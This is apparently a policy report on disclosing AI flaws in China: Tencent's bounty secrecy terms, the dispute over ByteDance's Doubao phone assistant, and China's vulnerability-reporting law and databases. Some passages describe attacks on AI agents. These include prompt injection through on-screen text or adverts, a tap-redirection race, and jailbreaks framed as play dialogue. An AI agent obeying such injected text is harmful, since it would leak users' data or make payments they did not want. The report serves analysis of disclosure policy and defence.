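The strongest practical objection is the number of reports. *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source software bounty in October 2026, after a sharp rise in automated submissions. Many were invalid, and Google had complained in March about reports of bugs that AI had made up. SecurityWeek reports that the Internet Bug Bounty, another program for widely used software, paused new submissions for a similar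 reason.

Those programs collect flaws in code, where a made-up bug wastes a reviewer's time but earns no reward. Jailbreaks would cause a different problem, because many of the reports would be genuine and software can keep rewording them. At 0DIN's lowest rate of $500, 860 accepted jailbreaks would cost $430,000, as much as Google had paid for all AI flaws by October 2025.

Universal jailbreak programs limit this cost through their rules. The company chooses the testers, and it also chooses the questions, so it can check answers against a fixed list. A method that works on only some of the questions earns a small discretionary award at most. These rules would suit Tencent or Alibaba, but a white hat with a single jailbreak prompt would still have to look for a buyer like 0DIN or report it for free.

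Content problems (discrimination, toxic output and misinformation) made up 41% of the roughly 320 public incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to vendors in their sample, yet only 5% of vendors accept reports of them. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably overstates how common these problems are compared with technical flaws, which get less coverage. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track content problems through dedicated reporting channels and usage monitoring, but they don't go as far as recommending payment for reports.

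This recommendation may be more useful in China than a general jailbreak bounty. Chinese providers have a legal duty to stop their models generating banned content, so they have a stronger reason than Western companies to learn about failures. But a company that paid for examples of banned political speech would be inviting strangers to produce what regulators want kept out of its service. A bounty limited to weapons or fraud would avoid much of that difficulty, and the company could test it with invited white hats before a release.

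## Secrecy terms, legal protection and the dispute over ByteDance's phone assistant

In its Chinese scoring standard, Tencent forbids white hats who report a flaw from spreading or publishing it in any form without permission. The ban also covers the report, how Tencent handled it, and the correspondence. Tencent can cancel the reward and disable the account of anyone who breaks this rule. If someone publishes a flaw before the repair, Tencent also reserves the right to take legal action.

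The ban continues after the repair, when a white hat may publish only with the center's approval. Tencent recommends a general article about the technique that doesn't name the product, and compares this to teaching people to fish instead of giving them a fish. Leaving out the name is reasonable for a database flaw, because other engineers can learn the same lesson without it. It is less helpful for an AI assistant, because users want to know whether their own assistant had the flaw, such as one that sent someone's contacts to a stranger.

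Tencent may also cancel a reward, recover money it has already paid and close the reporter's account if, in a dispute over a severity grade, the reporter invents facts, "maliciously smears" the platform or abuses its staff. The smearing clause is a problem because Tencent also bans reporters from publishing the correspondence. Suppose a white hat thinks a flaw in Yuanbao deserved 6 points and Tencent gave it 5, a difference of 3,145 yuan. If she complains in public, she can't show that she isn't making things up without posting the correspondence and breaking the ban.

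Tencent may never have used this power, and it would probably need a lawsuit to get cash back from someone who refused to return it. Security coins would be easier to cancel. They don't expire, so someone who reports often could lose a large balance.

Tencent's English policy allows foreign reporters to publish only after Tencent has closed the report, fixed the flaw and authorised both the publication and its content in writing. By reporting, they also grant Tencent a perpetual, irrevocable, royalty-free licence to modify and publish the report, build commercial products on it, and pass these rights to others. Under the Chinese standard, by contrast, Tencent asks for the reporter's permission before it publishes an analysis of a report on its website.

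The licence is non-exclusive, so the white hat still owns the work. Private crowdsourced tests usually have stricter terms, and the client expects to own the reports. But the licence doesn't depend on payment. If a foreign white hat sent in a new jailbreak technique, Tencent could refuse a reward and still use the technique to improve a filter that it sells to other companies.

Refused reports also show that the secrecy terms suit model flaws badly. Tencent won't normally fix a jailbreak that it has declined to accept, so the condition in the English terms that it has fixed the flaw is, read literally, never met. A white hat could argue that a ban on disclosing vulnerabilities doesn't cover something Tencent doesn't regard as a vulnerability. That argument is weaker under the Chinese rules, which also cover reports and correspondence. In practice, Tencent has little besides the account to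 withhold from someone it hasn't paid.

### Other companies' terms

Other Chinese centers use some of the same language as Tencent. The social networking app Soul (2021) published its first scoring standard with general principles almost identical to Tencent's. Soul supports responsible disclosure and condemns anyone who uses flaws to frighten users or attack competitors. Smaller companies probably copy these texts instead of drafting their own, which would also spread any faults in them.

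On HackerOne, Alibaba, TikTok and Lark can each refuse to let a reporter publish. Open-source projects are less restrictive. MiniMax credits reporters when it announces a fix for OpenRoom, and MindStudio includes disclosure as a regular step in handling a flaw, after reporting and assessment.

Western companies also ask researchers to keep their findings confidential at first. OpenAI's 2023 disclosure policy told them to keep details confidential until its security team authorised their release, which the team aimed to do within 90 days. Google has long asked for reasonable advance notice and usually refuses a reward to people who publish without giving it. Both policies restrict researchers, but one who has heard nothing after 90 days can cite OpenAI's target.

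The invitation-only programs are much closer to Tencent's Chinese rules. In 2025 the nondisclosure agreement for OpenAI's biology bounty covered prompts, the model's answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's invited testers have sometimes worked on an unreleased filter, and companies rarely give such access without a promise of confidentiality. Secrecy is easier to justify in these programs, because a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons could help somebody kill people. Testers also know the terms when they apply, whereas Tencent's ban covers every flaw in every product.

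Tencent follows different rules when its own researchers find flaws in other companies' products. Tencent Xuanwu Lab posts an entry without details when it discovers a flaw. It publishes the details shortly after the maker releases a patch, and no later than 90 days after the first report. The lab alone decides the exact date. Under Tencent's bounty rules, an outsider who disclosed a WeChat flaw this way would lose the reward and might face legal action.

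Tencent could reply that an anonymous account holder may not be able to judge what is safe to publish, as a professional lab can. If that were the main concern, an extendable deadline would be enough. Tencent aims to fix even low-risk web flaws within seven working days, so a 90-day deadline would give it about ten times as long as it plans to need.

Companies in the Tencent group have also accepted that outsiders would publish. In 2023, researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that routinely publishes its findings, reported flaws in keyboard software made by Sogou, a Tencent subsidiary. Sogou (2023) replied with links to its fixed versions for Android and Windows, asked the researchers to test them, and requested the exact time, website and content of the coming publication "so that we can prepare in advance". The researchers had no reward to lose, and Sogou seems to have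 had little choice except to fix the flaws and prepare for publication.

### Safe harbor and criminal law

A safe harbor is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its testing rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI, compared with 18% of the rest. The difference may have little to do with AI, because a company that has updated its policy to cover AI probably pays more attention to the whole document, including its legal terms.

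Neither Tencent's Chinese standard nor its English policy contains a safe harbor. Tencent promises thanks and rewards to people who act in the spirit of a white hat, but this is not a legal commitment. In the English policy, it tells testers to obey applicable laws and warns that it may take "additional steps" against some violations. Its separate testing codes and terms of service could include a safe harbor, though one would more naturally appear next to the threat of legal action. Alibaba offers a safe harbor on HackerOne.

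This matters more in China because the criminal threshold is low. Under a 2011 interpretation by China's highest court and its top prosecutors, any one of the following can make it a crime to obtain data from a computer system, or take control of it, without permission:

- Ten sets of login credentials for payment or other financial services.
- 500 sets of other login credentials.
- Control of 20 computers.
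- 5,000 yuan in illegal income, or 10,000 yuan in losses to others.

At five times these amounts, the maximum sentence rises from three years to seven.

White hats can easily pass some of these limits by accident when testing an AI agent. If a tester puts hidden instructions on a public web page to see whether an assistant obeys them, the page could hijack the assistant of every stranger who asks for a summary of it, perhaps twenty in an afternoon. The safe method is to use a page that only the tester can open. Attacks that waste computing power are also risky, since an endless loop could plausibly cost the operator 10,000 yuan. Prosecutors would still have to show that the test amounted to one of the computer offences.

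These offences don't fit a jailbreak well, because the user has taken no data and controls no computer. The user may face a greater legal risk by posting the banned text online as proof, because the authorities could treat that as spreading it.

A safe harbor couldn't remove all of these risks, because the state brings criminal cases and a company can't promise what the police will do. In the Yuan Wei case, Jiayuan's parent company reported a theft by an unknown person, and a promise not to pursue researchers might not have stopped that complaint. A clear written authorisation naming the tester, the accounts and the dates would have helped, and crowdsourcing platforms can provide roughly that.

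The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would not bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. Chinese prosecutors are not known to have made a similar commitment.

### The dispute over the Doubao phone assistant

Companies write their rules on the assumption that white hats will contact them before going public. In February 2026 ByteDance complained that some people had gone public first.

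The product was a phone assistant that ByteDance had launched under the name of its chatbot, Doubao. According to TechNode's *ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone* (2025), it was announced on 1 December 2025 with ZTE's nubia M153 phone. The assistant has system-level permissions, so it can read the screen and tap on it as the owner would. For example, when a user asks for a taxi, the assistant opens a taxi app and books the ride.

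Large apps blocked ByteDance's phone assistant within days (Sacks, 2026, *China's Agentic AI Controversy*). Taobao and Alipay refused it, and WeChat said the phone had triggered its high-risk security controls. Banks couldn't tell the assistant's actions from the customer's. Critics called it a "burglar" with "god's fingertips". Its defenders thought the objections were mostly about business, since an assistant that works across every app takes traffic and data away from the companies that own those apps.

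There was also a dispute over videos in those first weeks. In one widely shared video, a user found their bank balance visible on the phone and on other devices logged in to the same Doubao account. The original was later removed. ByteDance responded to the privacy complaints in a series of statements listed by DoNews. On 3 December it said that users had to authorise the high-risk permissions and that it did not store screen content. Two days later it restricted the assistant's use in financial apps, in some games and for running up scores or rewards. Media reported that regulators had summoned ByteDance executives, but a source told TechNode that this was untrue.

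ByteDance issued its statement about security flaws on 27 February 2026, after claims had circulated online that the assistant was vulnerable. According to DoNews' one-sentence summary, ByteDance called the claims "black PR", the Chinese term for paid negative publicity, condemned malicious competition, and said it had received no report through the proper process and had upgraded its protections. DoNews' headline adds that ByteDance accused people of exaggerating the risk. An automated news summary, which calls the product "Douyin Assistant" and probably means this one, says the claims appeared in videos. It also says ByteDance warned that unauthorised disclosure might breach the Vulnerability Regulations, which restrict publishing flaws before a fix is available.

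It is unclear who made the videos, what exactly they showed, and whether anyone had tried to report the flaws privately. Without these details, ByteDance's claims cannot be checked against another account.

The claim that ByteDance received no proper report is the most believable, since the company would know and someone with a receipt could embarrass it. But the claim is weak evidence about whether the flaws were real, and it depends on what ByteDance counts as proper. It is unclear on what terms its Chinese center accepts reports of AI flaws, so ByteDance might not have counted a message to customer service or a report that a reviewer rejected as a content problem.

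ByteDance's accusation of exaggeration is hard to reconcile with its statement that it had upgraded its protections, since the upgrade presumably means there was something to improve. But a company may add defences as a precaution, and a real flaw can still be overstated. For example, a video can show an attack working once on a phone that the attacker has set up to be vulnerable.

Without evidence of who paid, the charge of paid smearing is the weakest of the three. Rivals had a motive. Several of the largest had already blocked the phone, and Chinese response centers condemn using flaws against competitors, which suggests that they think it happens. But a paid critic can still be right about a flaw. If ByteDance had upgraded its protections and then published the conditions under which each attack had worked, viewers could have judged the risk without knowing anyone's motive.

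The dispute seems to have ended without a public finding. No court ruling, official penalty or detailed technical account of the February flaws is known. ByteDance kept developing the product and released a consumer version on 14 September 2026. Ma (2026), in *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*, reports that the function that operates other apps was still in beta.

By then ByteDance could also cite an outside test. IT之家's *豆包手机助手通过泰尔实验室首批端云协同机密计算能力评测* (2026) reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, had tested how the assistant protects data between the phone and the cloud and given it L5, the highest of five levels. The test's 15 parts included encryption, key management, access control and whether the phone can verify the cloud computer it connects to. The result is useful evidence that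 strangers can't easily read a user's data in transit. None of the parts that IT之家 names covers hidden instructions on the screen, so an assistant could pass and still follow a malicious message.

ByteDance proposed a protocol that lets apps allow or refuse the assistant's automated operation, and held a 30-day public consultation. By the time the consultation ended in October, 151 apps had refused, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone*. They included WeChat, Taobao, Alipay and the chatbots DeepSeek and Kimi. An app loses little by refusing, and its refusal could reflect either security concerns or rivalry, so the list doesn't show which side was right in February.

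### Independent research on the assistant

Security researchers had studied the assistant more systematically than a short video could. Positive Technologies' *AI‑powered smartphone* (2026), a summary by a Russian security company, describes an analysis by the security firm DARKNAVY. No source connects DARKNAVY's work to the February videos. It identified four weaknesses:

- The assistant works with elevated system privileges. If its checks on who is giving orders are weak, an attacker could use those privileges to read data or install apps.
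- In some situations it takes a screenshot, compresses it and uploads it to a cloud server for analysis. An app can block screenshots of sensitive pages, but not every developer has done this.
- There is a delay between the moment the assistant decides where to tap and the tap itself. If a new window opens in between, a tap meant for "cancel" could land on "pay".
- The model may treat text or images on the screen as instructions. An attacker could use a message or an advert for prompt injection and, as part of a longer attack, get private data out.

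The assistant has safeguards against these attacks, but Positive Technologies notes that prompt injection takes little skill and has no general remedy. In *When AI starts to take actions*, a conference talk about hacking AI-operated smartphones, DARKNAVY researcher Shi describes a prompt-based technique that still worked in February 2026 despite recent defences.

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), a team led from Tsinghua University, also used the Doubao assistant as the main example in a security study of phone agents. The paper is dated 11 February, 16 days before ByteDance's statement, and includes adversarial prompts with a warning that they are for research only. Nothing links it to the videos either. ByteDance is not known to have accused these researchers of smearing it, which is weak evidence that it objected more to how the videos presented the flaws than to outside research itself.

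ByteDance's TikTok handled a publicised flaw much more smoothly. ChinaTechNews' *AI found TikTok flaw that could expose a phone’s camera* (2026) reports that DepthFirst, an American startup, used a modified version of Z.ai's GLM model to find a chain of flaws in open-source components of the app. An employee showed *The Washington Post* a video of the flaws being used to remotely access a phone's camera and photos while someone browsed TikTok on it. DepthFirst had reported the flaws through TikTok's security program, and TikTok confirmed and fixed them before publication. TikTok said it had no evidence that anyone had used them against its users.

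DepthFirst got publicity, and TikTok got time to fix the flaws. The two cases differ in the order of events, but also in the kind of flaw and who found it. The TikTok flaws were in code that engineers could correct, and DepthFirst is a named company that benefits from being seen to behave responsibly. An anonymous user who notices that a phone assistant obeys text in an advert has less reason to wait before going public, and may not know that a reporting channel exists.

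### Secrecy before and after a repair

ByteDance's best argument is that users of the assistant could do little to protect themselves in the days after the videos appeared, while attackers could learn from the videos immediately. A demonstration of prompt injection may reveal the whole attack, since the attack can be a sentence of ordinary text. Because the assistant can operate other apps, a copied attack that succeeds could do more damage than one aimed at a chatbot. A company that learns of a flaw from social media has to repair it while people are already trying to exploit it.

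The best argument on the other side is that users needed to know about the risk to decide whether to avoid opening their bank's app on the phone, switch the assistant off, or not buy the phone. The company selling the phone had a reason to play down the risk. Outsiders also provide the only check on how a company grades flaws in its own products. If every report stays secret, nobody can tell a company with few flaws from one that rejects most reports.

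For ordinary software, the arguments for secrecy and for publication mostly apply at different times. Secrecy protects users until they have the repair, and publication afterwards lets others learn from the mistake and check the company's work. Some people are slow to update, which justifies delaying publication but not a permanent veto over it. The ban on publishing correspondence has the least to do with safety. A reviewer's message explaining why a repaired flaw was rated "medium" would not help an attacker, but it could be very useful to other white hats deciding whether to report to Tencent.

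Prompt injection has no clear repair date, because a company can make it rarer without ever being sure that it is gone. A rule that forbids publication until the repair is complete could therefore apply for as long as the product exists. But publishing every working prompt immediately would give attackers a steady supply.

Separating the result from the method often helps when disclosing a security problem. Sacks describes a study by the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank, of AI agents on six smartphones. The agents used accessibility permissions, which exist to help people with disabilities, to read everything on the screen without telling the user. Some phones turned the permission off after the task and others left it on. Phone owners can act on these findings, which give attackers almost nothing to copy.

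White hats could disclose prompt injection in stages, much as Xuanwu Lab already posts an entry without details first and publishes the rest within 90 days. For the phone assistant, a researcher could announce on the first day that on-screen text can make it send out private data, and give the working prompt only to the company. Someone might still rediscover the prompt, but the announcement would reveal little because the general weakness was well known by February 2026.

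A company could allow this in its own terms, but a white hat in China would still have to consider the Vulnerability Regulations. A company's permission doesn't override the law, and even a short notice might count as publishing a flaw before it is repaired.

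## What Chinese law requires companies to report

The Vulnerability Regulations require suppliers of network products to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The ministry issued them on 12 July 2021 with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. They contain nothing specific to AI. They don't settle whether a chatbot is a "product" or which of its faults are "security vulnerabilities", so it is unclear how much of what white hats find in a chatbot companies must report to the state.

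### Who has to do what

Duan and Xie, in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, sort the duties by who bears them. The two lawyers, from the Chinese firm Han Kun, distinguish three groups:

- Product providers must keep a channel for reports open and save its logs for at least six months. When they learn of a flaw they must verify it at once, repair it promptly and report it to the ministry's database, NVDB, within two days. If the fault is in somebody else's component, they must tell its maker immediately. If users need to update, providers must warn them and help.
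- Network operators, meaning those who own, manage or provide services through a network, must also keep a channel and logs. They must verify and repair flaws in their own systems, but the Regulations don't require them to report those flaws.
- People and organisations that find, collect or publish flaws must follow limits on what they publish and to whom they pass it. Anyone who sets up a platform to collect flaws must register it with the ministry.

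The Regulations also encourage providers to reward people who report flaws, so a response center that offers rewards does slightly more than the law requires. DeepSeek and Moonshot have no known reward program but still need a channel for receiving reports. A general contact address might be enough if someone monitors it.

According to the technology news site The Stack, a provider's report must include the product's name, model and version, and the flaw's technical characteristics, harm and scope. The ministry then shares the report with a police notification center and with CNCERT, the national emergency response team for computer networks, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

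The two-day deadline for reporting to the ministry is shorter than the time Tencent allows itself to judge a report. If a white hat reports a flaw in the Yuanbao app on a Friday evening, Tencent promises to confirm receipt by Monday and give a verdict within three working days, by Wednesday. If the two days began with the white hat's report, the deadline would fall on Sunday. *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021) describes the duties as starting when the provider discovers a vulnerability or learns that one exists. A company can argue that it doesn't know a flaw exists until its staff have reproduced it. That reading is sensible, because otherwise companies would send the ministry every mistaken report they received, but the text doesn't clearly adopt it.

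A company also has to report any fault that legally counts as a vulnerability, even if it pays no reward for the fault or its own rules put it out of scope.

### What a white hat may publish

A white hat may not publish a product flaw before the provider offers a fix. A white hat who thinks it is necessary to publish earlier must first discuss it with the provider and then report to the industry ministry and the police, who decide. The white hat must publish the fix or other precautions along with the flaw, and may not release tools made for exploiting it. While the state is hosting a major event, white hats need police consent to publish flaws.

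The Regulations also forbid "malicious hype" and deliberate exaggeration of a flaw's dangers. ByteDance made much the same accusations in the dispute over its phone assistant. Whether a video exaggerates is a matter of judgement, and a company is rarely neutral when the video makes its product look bad.

Under a separate rule for hosted systems, nobody may publish the details of flaws in networks and systems that an operator is using. The rule has no exception for flaws the operator has fixed. It probably stops applying after the repair, since the system no longer has the flaw, but a cautious white hat wouldn't rely on that. Tencent probably has a lighter reporting duty for a flaw in Yuanbao's servers than for one in the Yuanbao app, but the white hat who finds the server flaw has less freedom to write about it.

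People who find a security flaw may not pass it, while it is undisclosed, to any foreign organisation or person other than the product's provider. A researcher in China can report a flaw in ChatGPT to OpenAI, because OpenAI is the provider. Selling a ChatGPT jailbreak to 0DIN, a foreign organisation that is not the provider, would break the rule if a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability.

It is less clear whether the law allows white hats to report Alibaba flaws through HackerOne. On a literal reading, a white hat who does so gives an undisclosed flaw to a foreign third party. Alibaba would answer that HackerOne only receives reports on its behalf. Ant Group avoids the problem, whether or not it meant to, because white hats report to its own portal.

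English accounts sometimes make the rules look harsher than they are. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* describes Article 4 as making it illegal to "collect, sell, or publish" information on flaws. The Chinese text prohibits only doing these things *illegally*. Without that word, Article 4 would outlaw every bug bounty in the country, even though the same Regulations encourage them.

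### Is a chatbot a product?

Garrigues' *China sets new rules on security vulnerability of network products* explains that most companies are at least network operators under these rules. Tencent clearly is one when it runs Yuanbao's servers, but it is less clear whether offering a chatbot over the internet also makes it a product provider.

The provider's duties fit products that a company supplies to others, because they involve versions, downstream manufacturers and users who need to install an upgrade. If a white hat can read a stranger's conversation by changing a number in a web address, the fault is on Tencent's server, nobody else runs a copy, and users have nothing to install. The drafting history also supports this reading. The 2019 draft, which DigiChina's *Chinese Rules for Managing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Published in Draft Form* (2019) translates, covered services and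 systems as well as products. The final version has "network products" in its title and "hardware and software" in its definition of scope.

The Cybersecurity Law, by contrast, covers services as well as products. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) translates the amended version, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under Article 24, providers of network products and services that discover vulnerabilities must act immediately, tell users promptly and report to the responsible departments "in accordance with regulations". A hosted chatbot is plainly a service. But the article sets no deadline, names no database and leaves the procedure to other regulations. The Vulnerability Regulations set out that procedure for products, but there is no obvious equivalent for services. Tencent could therefore accept that it must report a server flaw and still be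 unsure where or when to do so.

A company that hosts a chatbot most likely has a general duty to report security flaws but no two-day deadline. A cautious company would report serious server flaws anyway, because regulators have no reason to object to an unnecessary report but could penalize the company for failing to make a required one.

The fines are small for a company of Tencent's size. A provider that fails to report first gets a warning, then a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan if it refuses to comply or the failure causes harm. The fine can reach 10 million yuan if the consequences are exceptionally severe, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. Operators that neglect repairs face the same penalties, except that the first warning can come with a fine of up to 50,000 yuan.

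The 2026 amendments matter more to white hats because they toughen the penalties for breaking the publication rules. In 2021, according to Duan and Xie, violators faced a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan only if they refused to correct the violation or the circumstances were serious. The amended law allows that fine for any violation and raises the range to 100,000 to 1 million yuan for refusals and serious cases.

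### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

The Regulations don't define "vulnerability". The Strategist's *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* describes vulnerabilities as weaknesses or flaws in software, hardware or organisational processes. A jailbreak could fit this description, because a model is loosely a kind of software, and it has a weakness if it writes forbidden instructions when the request is phrased as dialogue in a play.

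Other definitions are narrower. The international CVE catalogue's policy defines a vulnerability as a weakness that damages a security property such as confidentiality. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that adversarial prompts and poisoned training data look like vulnerabilities but don't meet this definition, and that CVE entries should be assigned to the software around the model. CVE policy isn't Chinese law, but Chinese engineers use the catalogue daily, and Tencent follows the same logic when it excludes content risks not caused by a security flaw.

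The rules would also work badly if every jailbreak counted as a vulnerability. Developers constantly learn of new ones, and each would have to be reported within two days. The ban on publishing before a fix might never end. In practice, Chinese researchers do publish work on jailbreaks. The Tsinghua study of phone agents included adversarial prompts, and the Shanghai evaluation gave the success rate of each disguise. Neither team is known to have got into trouble. This suggests that the authorities tolerate such research, though they may give universities more latitude than an anonymous account.

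However, officials are starting to use the term "vulnerability" more broadly. The organisers of the 2025 national test counted model-specific findings as flaws, and the state now has databases for AI vulnerabilities. A company that paid for jailbreaks from its security budget would also find it harder to tell the ministry that jailbreaks aren't security flaws. This may be another reason to exclude them from a reward program, although no company is known to have cited it.

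For now, a jailbreak that only produces banned text is probably not reportable under the Regulations. A prompt injection that exposes data or runs commands is probably reportable if it affects a product, because it has the same result as any other attack.

### Apps, code and weights

Tencent distributes the Yuanbao phone app, so the two-day reporting duty applies to a flaw in the app itself. It also applies to the faulty check in Moonshot's Kimi Code, which runs on the user's computer.

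The script flaw in the "Preview" tab of Kimi's website falls into the other category, because Moonshot repairs it on its own servers and is only an operator there. The company's duties differ for the two flaws, even though it made both products and the two could do similar damage to a user.

ByteDance's phone assistant combines both types. Its software runs on a phone made by ZTE, and the model that interprets the screen runs in the cloud. If the software had a flaw, ByteDance would count as its provider, and if ZTE learned of the flaw first, it would have to tell ByteDance immediately. If the cloud model obeyed text in an advert, the phone would behave dangerously because of a fault located elsewhere. A regulator would probably look at the phone as a whole, since that is what people buy.

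Downloadable open-source code also appears to count as a product, since nothing in the Regulations limits them to software that people pay for. If Tencent is the provider of HunyuanDiT, the two-day period began when the Zero Day Initiative reported the loading flaw on 22 May 2025. Tencent should then have reported the flaw to the ministry by 24 May, 191 days before the public learned the details. It is not known whether Tencent did.

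It is hard to say who the provider is when volunteers maintain the code. The maintainers may live in several countries and have no legal entity to fine. Tencent's QClaw uses OpenClaw, so if a flaw in OpenClaw also affects QClaw, Tencent must notify OpenClaw's maintainers and report the effect on its own product. White hats have neither duty, though Tencent refers them to the developer and the national platforms.

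Model weights are the hardest case. If loading a weights file can run commands hidden in it, as with HunyuanDiT, that is an ordinary software flaw. But a developer can't fix a jailbreak in copies people have already downloaded, so the duties to fix the product and help users upgrade would amount to publishing a better model. A regulator who wanted to learn about jailbreaks would do better to use the rules on generative AI than the Vulnerability Regulations.

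### Unlawful output and incidents

Separate rules on chatbots' content, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 14, a provider that finds unlawful content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through further training or other means, and report to the responsible departments, which for online content means mainly the Cyberspace Administration.

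The reporting duty in the Measures has no minimum severity and doesn't depend on a security flaw. If a white hat sends Tencent banned text that Yuanbao wrote in the form of a play, they will probably get no reward, but Tencent has now found unlawful content. If the response center marks the report "ignored" and tells nobody, the company may have breached a legal duty that its security staff don't normally handle. Companies presumably don't report every bad answer to the authorities, and how they choose which ones to report isn't public.

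The same article poses a risk to white-hat testers. A provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activities must warn or restrict the user, keep records and report the matter. Testing a filter doesn't fit the term "illegal activities" well, but the evidence attached to a jailbreak report shows the tester asking for banned text.

Article 49 of the Cybersecurity Law also requires an operator that discovers prohibited material published by users to stop its transmission, delete it, keep records and report it. This would apply if a user posted a banned play on WeChat.

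Companies report incidents, meaning events that have already caused harm, through a different route from flaws. Since 1 November 2025, the Cyberspace Administration's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents have required ordinary operators to report incidents classed as "relatively major" or worse to its provincial office within four hours. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. A leak of more than a million people's personal data meets the threshold for reporting.

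A white hat who uses one test account to read another's conversation hasn't caused an incident of that size. But outsiders may also be able to exploit the fault, and Article 44 of the Cybersecurity Law requires an operator to notify users and the authorities when a leak of personal information "may have occurred". Tencent would have to check its logs for signs that someone else had already exploited it.

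| What the company learns of | What it must do | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in an app or downloadable program | Verify, repair, warn users, report | Two days | The industry ministry's NVDB, which informs the police and CNCERT |
| Flaw in a hosted service | Verify, repair, probably report | None stated | Unclear |
| Unlawful output from a model | Stop, remove, correct, report | "Promptly" | Mainly the Cyberspace Administration |
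| Relatively major incident | Contain and report | Four hours, or one for critical infrastructure | Provincial cyberspace office; for critical infrastructure, the sector's protection department and the police |
| Jailbreak with no unlawful output or breach | Probably nothing | None | None |

One attack can appear in several rows. If hidden text in a document made an AI app send out a user's contacts and then write banned slogans, the company would report the app's faulty permission check to the industry ministry and the slogans to the Cyberspace Administration. Neither regulator would necessarily know that the same prompt injection caused both.

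### Databases for AI flaws

In 2026 the state began collecting AI flaws separately, in more than one place. NVDB, where companies must report flaws within two days, consists of a main database and several specialised ones. 中华网's *聚铭网络成功入选工信部NVDB通用网络产品安全漏洞专业库技术支撑单位* (2026), an announcement from the security company Juming, lists AI products among the areas the specialised databases cover.

The other collector is CNNVD, an older national database that takes voluntary reports. Trivium China's *China’s vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026) reports that on 2 April 2026 CNNVD issued a bulletin about a surge of AI-related flaws over ten days in late March. Later in April, CNNVD opened a National AI Security Vulnerability Database (AIVD). ITBear, a Chinese technology site, reports that in July CNNVD launched an alliance whose members promise to follow rules for finding,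 reporting, handling and disclosing AI flaws.

CNNVD named the first companies to support AIVD on 22 September, at a conference in Chongqing. One of them, Venustech, says its work includes submitting and verifying flaws and helping with emergencies. 新浪财经's *360首批入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库优秀技术支撑单位* (2026) credits 360, another of the companies, with finding and submitting AI flaws. It isn't clear whether outsiders' reports to 360's response center can end up in AIVD.

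Neither AI database is known to have published a definition of an AI flaw, so it is unclear whether either accepts jailbreaks. Chongqing Daily reported that one of the main speeches at the Chongqing conference covered open scientific questions in testing the safety of language models, so the experts may not have agreed on a definition either.

The commercial platforms are also moving closer to the ministry. On 10 November 2026, 18 of them, including Butian and Vulbox, signed a code of conduct with NVDB. 第一财经's *首批18家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026) describes the code's 18 articles, which cover registration, managing users, running events, and collecting, assessing, handling and publishing flaws. The announcement doesn't mention AI, but the code would presumably cover a crowdsourced test of a chatbot on Butian or Vulbox.

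### Where the reports go

The main study of what happens to reports after they reach the state is by Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. They worked from public documents, including the Regulations, the databases' charters, lists of member companies and the help pages of the ministry's platform, and reconstructed a route with three steps:

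- A company reports a flaw to NVDB.
- The ministry shares it with CNCERT, as the Regulations require.
- CNCERT runs a database of its own, CNVD, and distributes its contents to partner organisations. These include the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, a contractor with links to the military, and a university center that studies advanced hacking.

In an interview with The Record, Cary compared this to making American companies report flaws to the civilian cybersecurity agency and then telling the CIA and NSA to work with that agency on the database.

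The study shows clearly who is connected to whom, but has weaker evidence of what information they share, because only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number could log in to NVDB and the researchers couldn't confirm which members see which reports. Their evidence that the state uses the flaws for hacking is indirect. Microsoft saw Chinese groups use more previously unknown flaws in 2022 and called the Regulations a "likely" cause, but Cary and Del Rosso note that less than a year of data doesn't establish a trend.

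They also found that CNVD published a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems from 2018 to 2020 and only ten in 2022. They infer that some manufacturers weren't getting reports back from the ministry. A foreign firm told them it had submitted flaws in its own products but received no reports of flaws that others had found in them. The ministry may be keeping reports secret, or its new bureaucracy may not work very well.

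CNNVD is more directly connected to intelligence, because the 13th Bureau oversees it. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that CNNVD had published some severe flaws late, and concluded that the ministry had probably kept them for its hackers. Private companies that support CNNVD must also supply flaws. Those in the top tier must employ at least 20 researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso calculate that the 151 supporting companies must provide at least 1,955 flaws a year in total. That figure comes from the entry requirements, not from a count of the flaws submitted.

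Cary and Del Rosso found that 48 of the 103 companies on NVDB's membership lists also supported CNNVD. Juming, already in CNNVD's top tier, is one of 35 companies that NVDB chose this year for its general product database. A company in Juming's position has a quota to fill for one database and may see reports from the other, but it is unknown whether it may use those reports to fill the quota.

These links matter for AI because AIVD belongs to CNNVD, which the intelligence ministry oversees. A white hat could report a flaw to AIVD thinking it was a public safety register. The Regulations openly encourage people to report to the databases of the industry ministry, the police, CNCERT and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which is the 13th Bureau's public name.

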